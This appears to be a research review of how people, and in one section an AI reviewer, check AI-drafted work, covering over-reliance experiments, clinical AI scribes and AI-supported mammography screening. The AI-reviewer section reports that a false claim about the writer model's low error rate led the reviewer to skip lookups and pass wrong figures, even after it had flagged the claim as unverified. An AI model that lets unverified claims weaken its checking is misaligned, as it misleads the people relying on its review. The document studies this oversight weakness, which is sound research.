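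| Situation | Change from Lijo's example | Minutes of checking | Errors escaping per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed worker who bears the full cost | None | 12.3 | 0.85 |
| Rational skipping | The AI errs in only 0.5% of drafts | 0 | 0.5 |
| Over-trust | The worker believes the AI errs in 1% of drafts | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Misplaced incentives | The worker bears 50 of the 600 minutes an error costs | 0 | 10 |
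| Overload | Each minute of the worker's time costs two, because other work is waiting | About 9 | About 1.7 |

Skipping checks needs no remedy when it is rational. Telling workers the AI's true error rate should correct over-trust, but it wouldn't help with people who already know the rate and don't face the consequences of errors. Making those people answerable for errors might help, unless they are overloaded and need fewer drafts or more colleagues. The causes can also combine, since someone with a long queue and little to lose has a reason to avoid finding out how often the AI is wrong.

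The table leaves out another possible explanation, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. A checker who trusts the AI too much may never look at the evidence, but a radiologist with automation bias may examine a scan and still accept a wrong suggestion, so more checking time might not help.

### When checkers know the error rate, or think they do

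Lijo tested part of his model on AI reviewers, not on people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked financial briefs written by a smaller Claude model by looking up lines of company accounts, as in the seeded-error test described earlier. Given the costs in its instructions, checking all nine lines was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. At 2% it checked nothing in three out of four briefs. At 5%, where checking everything was about as good a choice as checking nothing, it checked every line in 54% of briefs. At 10% and above it always checked every line. Under the formula, the reviewer would check a little more each time the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines.

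Lijo then planted errors in 30% of a set of 40 drafts and had the reviewer check the set twice. When he told it the true error rate, it checked every draft and no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up for 29 of the drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the times given in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later trouble.

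The reviewer corrected an error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, and every wrong figure that got through was one it had not looked up, so automation bias doesn't explain these failures. Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the writer's track record as unverified helped little. With that warning, it called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 reviews but checked nothing in those 26, and 17.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

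These results matter for offices that use one AI to review another. They are weak evidence about people, because the AI reviewer followed a prompt that stated the cost of each action. People at work have to guess those costs, and they get tired and bored.

A field experiment with recruiters comes closer to ordinary work. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and choose candidates with strong mathematical skills. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he could tell whether each choice was right. Some recruiters had no AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or almost always, depending on the group, and were told how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accurate choices. The main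 analysis covers the last 32 applications, which followed a practice phase with feedback.

Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% accurate AI spent about 10 seconds more. Those with the 85% accurate AI spent 1.4 seconds less than the group without AI, a difference small enough to be chance. The group with the better AI also followed its recommendation 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the group with the weaker AI. So recruiters put in less effort with the better AI, as the checking model predicts. But the stated accuracy and the real accuracy changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of what recruiters read in the instructions from the effect of what they learned in practice.

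Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Recruiters with the weaker AI chose correctly about one percentage point more often than those with the stronger one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, but it was still only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

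The recruiters' accuracy also makes it hard to blame inattention. Those without AI were right about 72% of the time, and those with the 85%-accurate AI were right about 74% of the time. If this second group had accepted every recommendation without reading the applications, they would have been right about 85% of the time. More careful attention might have helped them recognise the AI's mistakes, but with the attention they did pay, they were well below the AI's own accuracy.

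The experiment also provides little evidence that less checking saves much time. The better AI saved no measurable time compared with working unaided, and the weaker one slowed people down while slightly improving their accuracy.

### Higher stakes and easier checks

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, but practice rounds with feedback gave them some idea of it. The main measure was how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestions.

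When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. To check a suggestion, they had to solve the maze themselves, which was harder in bigger mazes. The researchers then highlighted the AI's proposed route, so that people could follow it and see whether it went through a wall. This reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted in the hardest mazes, but made no clear difference in easy and medium ones, where it saved less effort.

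The form of the explanation also mattered. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") gave the same information as the highlighted route, but people had to trace it through the maze step by step. It worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, though the group had only 15 people. These findings are consistent with Lijo's prediction that people miss fewer errors when checking is easier.

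Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. They got no feedback during these rounds, so the extra money probably changed how hard they tried more than what they believed about the AI. At least some people who accept wrong answers are choosing not to check, and will check if they have more to gain.

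Experiments with chatbots show a similar effect of rewards, and also how much people still accept uncritically. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and let them consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

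In their first experiment, with 359 people, participants without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the assistant also raised their average confidence by almost 12 percentage points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

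Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often this happens, because the wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves, and the group without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some participants who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it comes from a comparison of randomly assigned groups. The lower figure includes participants who never opened the assistant, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

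In a later experiment with 450 people, half received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the assistant, the payments and feedback raised the proportion of its wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still accepted most of them. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

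That experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which one caused the effect. The money raised the stakes, while the feedback could have corrected over-trust by revealing the assistant's mistakes. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for managers, but 20 cents on a puzzle is a poor stand-in for a professional's reputation, and a puzzle has no source document to check against.

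### Time pressure and being watched

There is less direct evidence for overload. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Of those who consulted the assistant, 72.3% accepted its wrong answers with the time limit and 74.6% did so without the limit. But when Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, they found that time pressure made people worse at correcting the assistant. The share of its wrong answers that people corrected fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6%, while the share they replaced with another wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 14%. A 30-second limit on a puzzle is very different from a long queue at work, where people also choose which drafts to leave unchecked.

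Accountability can also make people rely on AI too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time, more often than any of them had been on their own. With its help, 24.7% of workers beat the AI's own accuracy when their reliance on it was private, but only 18.5% did when a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on it. An employer who tries to get people to check AI's work more carefully may therefore lead them to reject good suggestions to look independent, which lowers accuracy and doesn't catch the AI's mistakes.

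## Doctors signing AI-drafted notes and messages

A doctor who signs the note for a patient's visit is responsible for its contents, even if an AI wrote every word. Pharmacists, insurers, courts and other doctors later rely on that note. AI scribes draft notes from a recording of the visit, and the doctor is still supposed to check the draft before signing it. These tools have spread quickly through hospitals and clinics because they are expected to cut the hours doctors spend typing.

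### From the recording to the signature

An AI scribe transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how this works at Stanford Health Care. The doctor records the visit with a phone app. Within minutes of the visit's end, the software fills in the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section of the note states that the doctor told the patient about the recording and reviewed the text, but it doesn't show how long the review took.

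The doctor mostly has to check the draft against memory. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) studied a scribe at Singapore General Hospital that produces a draft in 10 to 30 seconds. The doctor reviews the draft, edits it and copies it into the patient's record. The scribe does not store the audio, so a doctor who can't remember whether a patient's pain began two weeks or two months ago can't replay the conversation.

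### How much time scribes save

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual for two months. Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time in their notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Those assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

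These averages include visits in which physicians left the scribe off, and the Nabla group used it in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla on, and notes for those visits normally take as long as any others, Nabla cut the time per note by about a third. But physicians decided when to use it and may have picked the visits where it helped most.

A much larger study in the journal *JAMA* followed clinicians at five US academic health systems for more than two years. It compared about 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues who did not use one, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Users spent 16 minutes less on documentation, a 10% reduction, and 13 minutes less in the electronic record as a whole. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) gives both figures per eight-hour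 shift. Users also saw about half a patient more per week. The study did not assign scribes at random, so some of the difference may be due to which clinicians chose to use them.

Time in the record outside working hours did not differ significantly between the two groups. MDLinx suggests that clinicians may still spend considerable time reviewing and refining drafts. That is possible, but total time in the record also includes tasks such as ordering blood tests, so it doesn't show how long clinicians spent on drafts.

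Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises a third study, in which 66 practitioners in two US states began using a scribe at different times over 24 weeks, in random order. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, lets researchers compare the same people before and after they get the tool. With the scribe, practitioners spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on notes. Their notes averaged between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5 on different aspects of quality, but notes with high average scores can still contain an occasional wrong dose.

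Tan and colleagues had observers sit in on 169 consultations and time nine doctors, all experienced with the scribe. The doctors used the scribe in 78 of the consultations. Documentation took 5.3 minutes per consultation without the scribe and 4.5 minutes with it. The second figure includes reviewing, editing and copying the draft, but the observers did not time the review separately. Total time per patient did not change measurably. Doctors spent more of the visit looking at the patient, so some of the benefit may have been better attention rather than faster work. They may also have checked the drafts more carefully than usual because someone was watching.

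If doctors needed another 48 seconds per consultation to make scribed notes as accurate as typed ones, the whole 0.8-minute saving would come from less checking, whereas none of it would if the signed notes were already as accurate. One extra missed error per hundred notes would cancel the saving if each took 80 minutes to correct. None of the four studies counted the errors left in signed notes, so they don't show how much of the time saved came from less checking.

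Some published time savings may leave out checking altogether. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a review of earlier research, records whether the people in each study edited the AI's notes. In most of the clinic studies it lists, they did. It lists editing as "not or unclear" for two simulations, one in German intensive care and one on discharge summaries in Sweden and Switzerland.

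### Errors in the drafts

How much checking a draft needs depends on how often it is wrong. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 volunteer physicians rated drafts of notes from their own visits. Of 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

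The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rate was probably higher. They also had a questionnaire about errors in front of them as they read, so they may have noticed more than they usually would.

Omissions were the most common fault, and physicians found them in 18% of drafts. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a simulation at MedStar Health, a US hospital group. Researchers and medical residents read out scripts based on 11 real visits, and one of two commercial AI scribes drafted the notes. Of the 44 drafts, 31 contained errors, 127 in all. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. One draft described an ear examination but left out which ear was examined.

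Omissions are hard to catch because nothing on the page shows them. A wrong drug name may look wrong, but a doctor will notice a missing detail only by remembering it from the visit, which gets harder after several more patients. A doctor can therefore read a whole draft carefully and still sign an incomplete note. In terms of Lijo's model of checking, omissions take longer to find than other errors, so even a well-informed doctor would let more of them through.

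Estimates of how many drafts are faulty vary widely with the standard used to judge them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used an AI model to look for errors in the 565 resulting drafts. They then used that model and one from another company to try to refute the suspected errors that seemed important enough to pursue. At least one error survived in 31.3% of drafts. Some notes of telephone consultations, for example, described a physical examination, which is impossible by phone. When Fox and colleagues varied the standard on a sample of the notes, the proportion with an error ranged from 28% to 97%.

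An error rate for AI drafts is hard to interpret unless someone has applied the same standard to notes that doctors wrote themselves. Fox and colleagues cite one such comparison, by a scribe vendor, which reported invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. The difference of 11 percentage points is about a third of the AI rate. The vendor was assessing its own product with a single yes-or-no question, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but doctors' own notes clearly contain errors too.

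A study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* found a clearer advantage for clinicians. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the human notes scored higher for every visit. The Hospitalist reports that for a patient with acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

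The recordings were difficult. NEJM Clinician notes that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. Real clinics have all of these, though perhaps not as often. More importantly, the raters saw the AI drafts before any doctor had edited them. The scores suggest that an unread draft is a poor substitute for a doctor's own note, but they don't show how good the draft would be after a doctor edited it.

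### What doctors change

Vendors can count how many words a doctor changes before signing. In 960 notes from the UC Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words per note and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. One physician changed 1.9% of words on average, and another changed 69.3%.

An unedited note may be one that the doctor read and found correct. Physicians in the pilot had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so they could have read every draft, corrected everything they noticed and still left far more than 15% unedited. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats the unedited notes as a sign that doctors are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, but the numbers don't establish this. A doctor may also edit a note and still miss an error, for example by shortening one sentence and overlooking the wrong dose in the next.

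The ratings and the edit counts came from separate sets of notes, so it is impossible to tell whether doctors left the drafts with serious errors unedited. If unedited notes contained serious errors as often as the rated drafts did, about 8 in every 1,000 notes would enter the record unedited and with a serious error. The number would be lower if doctors mostly left good drafts alone. This estimate excludes errors in notes that doctors edited but did not fully correct.

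The edits doctors make are better evidence that they check. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication. Only 7% involved tone or how certain a statement sounded. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 mg. People who only skim a draft for readability would make few edits like that.

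The researchers selected notes that clinicians had edited, so the sample can't show how often clinicians leave a draft alone. Comparing a draft with its final version also misses any error that appears in both.

The same research group interviewed 30 clinicians, most of them heavy users, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). The clinicians described drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's, or included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come in to discuss it. Some drafts presented a suspected diagnosis as confirmed. Clinicians often added that the patient had denied having particular symptoms, which can matter as much to a diagnosis as the symptoms that are present.

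Doctors also edited for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They added detail to support a bill or satisfy an insurer, and shortened drafts that were too long. A count of changed words doesn't separate these edits from corrections of errors. An AI scribe that learned a doctor's billing phrases would need fewer edits without getting any more facts right.

### Errors that remain after signing

An audit of signed notes can show what doctors miss when they check them, and two small studies in emergency departments come close to such an audit. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a randomised trial with children leaving a paediatric emergency department. An AI model drafted the discharge documents for 58 children, and staff assembled them from standard templates for another 59.

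Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements unsupported by the child's record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations the model had expanded wrongly. An invented event may stand out to a doctor who has just treated the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation still looks like a proper medical term, so the doctor has to stop and consider whether it is the right one.

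Yesil concludes that hospitals can't treat a signature as proof of safety. By the same figures, though, doctors read most drafts closely enough to remove four out of five unsupported statements. Reviewers judged none of the errors in the 117 final medical records to be seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-drafted cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%. UC Davis physicians found a similar rate in unedited drafts, so the trial was too small to show how well doctors filter out dangerous mistakes before signing.

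The other study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 AI drafts and found one that described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, but the least experienced left it in. One error can't establish a pattern, but it fits the concern that junior staff will find it hardest to check work they have rarely done themselves.

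The researchers also found six omissions in the drafts and looked up what the same physicians had written by hand about those cases. The handwritten notes left out the same item 21 times out of 36. An auditor who looked only at the AI notes would have blamed the tool for all six omissions, even though doctors working alone often made them too. The omitted details may not have been worth recording.

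### Replies to patients' messages

Many patients now write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals have AI draft the replies. A reply is shorter than a visit note, so it is quicker to check, but it goes straight to the patient, who may act on it without medical training.

Biro, Handley and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 physicians 18 drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. These figures are less ambiguous than those from UC Davis because every unedited reply counted here contained a known error. It is unclear whether the physicians skimmed the drafts or read them without recognising the mistakes.

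The experiment did not involve real patients, and physicians may take more care when someone could get hurt. It also does not show how many errors the same physicians would have made writing the replies themselves. Still, it is the most worrying result in this area on how reliably a doctor's review catches errors.

Research at Dartmouth points to the opposite problem, too much editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would spend writing their own, and mentions an analysis of 146,000 conversations. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), makes a narrower case, because it estimated the amount of editing and did not time it. The team trained models on 144,000 of those conversations and tested the drafts on about 700 messages.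 An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated how much the clinician would have to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply. The best drafts reduced this estimated editing by 25% to 26%. The team left timing clinicians' edits for later research.

The estimate also assumes that clinicians want the reply they would have written themselves. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, editing fell by only 24%, so good doctors evidently answer the same message in different ways. A doctor who accepts a sound reply in someone else's style saves time without letting an error through, so editing less than the Dartmouth measure predicts does not necessarily mean taking less care.

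Some of the differences were substantive. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%. A missing question is especially hard to notice, because the doctor can't recall it from a visit and has to think through the case afresh.

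Time savings in practice look small. Seegmiller and colleagues cite three earlier evaluations in which drafts saved clinicians minimal time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote the paper, told Dartmouth that physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that drafts would help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. Where drafts save no time, reading and editing them must take about as long as writing did. Spending that time doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a doctor can use it to improve the tone of a reply and still miss a wrong dose.

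Newer drafts may need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages from radiotherapy patients. They expected drafts from two hospital-run systems to take less effort to edit than drafts from Epic, an electronic records company. The hospital's drafts were rated higher mainly for completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness. A doctor has less reason to edit a complete and kindly worded reply, so editing time could fall faster than the number of errors.

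### When AI made doctors slower

Doctors can also use AI to think through a case, with no draft to sign. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while they decided how to manage patients in written case descriptions. Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than those with only their usual resources, and their answers scored 6.5 percentage points higher.

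In this trial, AI made the physicians slower but improved their work, so there was no time saving that reduced checking could explain. They may have spent the extra time questioning GPT-4's suggestions, or just typing prompts and reading long answers. They also had to produce their own reasoning about each case, whereas a doctor can sign a finished AI-drafted note without doing so.

### Harm to patients

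There is very little direct evidence that AI-drafted notes or messages have harmed patients. The UCLA trial recorded one mild adverse event. Physicians in both scribe groups said they "occasionally" found clinically significant inaccuracies, but an inaccuracy that a physician notices before signing need not reach a patient.

Physicians' reports from routine use show what kinds of errors AI scribes make, but not how often. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, sent from within a scribe app. They found 467 comments across 50,123 visits, from 55 of the 470 physicians. Among the safety-related comments, the largest group (72) concerned medication errors, such as misspelled drug names and wrong doses. Physicians may have corrected many more errors without reporting them, and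 the comments would not include errors they missed. In a separate survey, some physicians thought the scribe prevented mistakes they used to make when typing and listening at the same time.

Some errors remain in notes after doctors sign them. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reports findings by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England about scribes in England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS uses 27 of these products, and none is regulated as a medical device. A wrong drug name in a patient's record is an escaped error, and it becomes a shifted cost if another doctor later prescribes from it.

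This research doesn't show that AI-drafted notes harm more patients than notes doctors write themselves, but it can't rule that out either. Suppose errors in ordinary notes harm one patient in a thousand and AI scribes double the rate. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and someone would have to trace each injury back to the note. Each scribe group in the UCLA trial had about that many visits, but physicians used the scribe in only a third of them, and the researchers assessed safety mainly by asking the physicians.

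## Removing the second reader in medical imaging

The trials of AI scribes did not count the errors left in signed notes. In breast cancer screening, researchers in Sweden removed a human check and then followed the women for two years to see which cancers had been missed.

Most European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (breast X-ray). Two radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 women, so nearly all second readings confirm that nothing is wrong. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The paper assumes that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, so a second reading for 1,000 women takes 20 hours, or about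 45 hours for each additional cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### How the Swedish trial used risk scores

The trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

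Radiologists in the AI group saw the score as they read. Lång and colleagues intended it to influence them, and expected them to call back fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low and to overlook fewer cancers when they knew it was high. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were told to display only after a first look without them.

Most of the cancers found were in a small group of women with high scores. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, radiologists found 244 cancers, 208 of them in the 2,875 women who scored 10. They found six among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, or about one per 5,000 women. A second reader of these low-scoring images would have had very few cancers left to find, unless the first reader was missing many.

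*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and the cancers found at screening for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers found later. In the table, a false positive is a woman whom radiologists called back for tests and who turned out not to have cancer.

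| | AI scores, mostly one reader | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings. Nobody timed the readings, so the saving of about 970 hours is an estimate that assumes 50 readings an hour. Radiologists may well take longer over each image when they read alone and have the AI's scores and marks to consider, but each reading would have to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving.

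### Cancers that appear between screenings

The number of cancers found at screening doesn't measure how many the readers missed. It can also rise through overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have troubled the woman. The better measure of the effect of dropping a check is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These are the errors that escape screening, and they usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. They can be identified without rereading the mammogram. A regional cancer registry records them in the same way for both groups, so careless reading can't keep them out of the count.

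The rates in the table correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By this count, dropping most second readings did not lead to more missed cancers.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, most of the extra cancers, chance aside, were either ones that the next screening round would have found or cases of overdiagnosis. Finding a cancer a round earlier can help a great deal. Hernström and colleagues point out that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez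 (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

The same caution applies to sensitivity, the proportion of all known cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, because radiologists found more cancers at screening. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on a reduction in interval cancers.

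### What "not inferior" means

Before the trial began, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers than with double reading in exchange for the lighter workload. A trial with such a limit is called a non-inferiority trial. It succeeds if the data rule out anything worse than the limit, even if they can't show that the new method is as good as the old one.

The interval cancer rate in MASAI's AI group was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the upper bound was below the limit of 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the 12% reduction non-significant.

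The trial only narrowly met its target. By the usual formula for confidence intervals, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit just past 1.20. The trial would then have missed its target, even though the AI group would still have had fewer interval cancers than the control group. Interval cancers are rare enough that a handful of cases can change the result, even in a trial of more than 100,000 women.

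Interval cancers also include many that no reader could have caught. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Only 37 (31%) showed visible signs of cancer, even in hindsight. If the share was the same in Sweden, readers could have caught only about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers. If worse reading caused all of a 20% rise in interval cancers, radiologists would then have missed nearly two-thirds more of the visible ones. The 20% limit therefore allows a much larger increase in the mistakes that a second reader exists to prevent.

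At the top of the confidence interval, the AI group would have had about 17 more interval cancers than under double reading. The 970 hours saved would then put the break-even error cost at about 57 hours per extra cancer, and few people would accept that trade. The trial's best estimate, however, is that there were no extra interval cancers. If that is right, the saving didn't depend on letting more errors through, even though all of it came from removing human checking.

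The second reader may still be useful. The AI group lost most of its second readings but gained risk scores and marks on suspicious spots, and the trial tested the two changes together. Dropping the second reader without adding AI would probably lead a programme to miss more cancers, as the earlier meta-analysis suggests, while keeping both readers and adding AI might lead it to miss fewer. In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists with AI as an independent third reader did better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. MASAI had no group with two readers and AI for every woman, so it can't show how many cancers a programme misses by using AI partly to save readers' time.

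### When the remaining reader trusts a wrong suggestion

With one reader left, accuracy depends heavily on what that person does when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

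These figures describe what happens after a wrong suggestion, not how often one occurs. The researchers made up the suggestions so that the first ten were correct and 12 of the remaining 40 (30%) were wrong. If a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points and 30% of suggestions are wrong, average accuracy falls by 18 points. If 1% are wrong, it falls by 0.6 points. Some of the gap may also reflect how much the right suggestions helped, because the study compared accuracy after right and wrong suggestions. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

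In screening, the dangerous suggestion is a reassuring score for a woman who has cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, gives an idea of how common that is. The version of Transpara that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and to 45.0% of interval cancers. If the same proportions held for MASAI's control group, about 85 of its women would have had a cancer and a score below 10, or 1.6 per 1,000. In the last 40 mammograms of Dratsch's experiment, the rate of wrong suggestions was 300 per 1,000. (A newer version of Transpara gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening, 93.5%, but to no more of the interval cancers.)

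Rare errors could be harder to catch, though. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every few minutes has reason to become suspicious, whereas one who sees thousands of correct low scores may stop looking carefully. So the experiment overstates how many mistakes wrong suggestions cause in everyday screening, but may understate how likely a radiologist is to accept any given wrong suggestion.

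A newer experiment also used a very high error rate, with about half of the AI estimates deliberately wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases, each with an estimate of cancer risk labelled as AI output. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. For those in their fourth and fifth years, the figures were 90.7% with a sound estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one, and they reported very little confidence in the wrong estimates. The trainees read written descriptions, not images, so the experiment tested how they judged a finding and not whether they would have spotted it.

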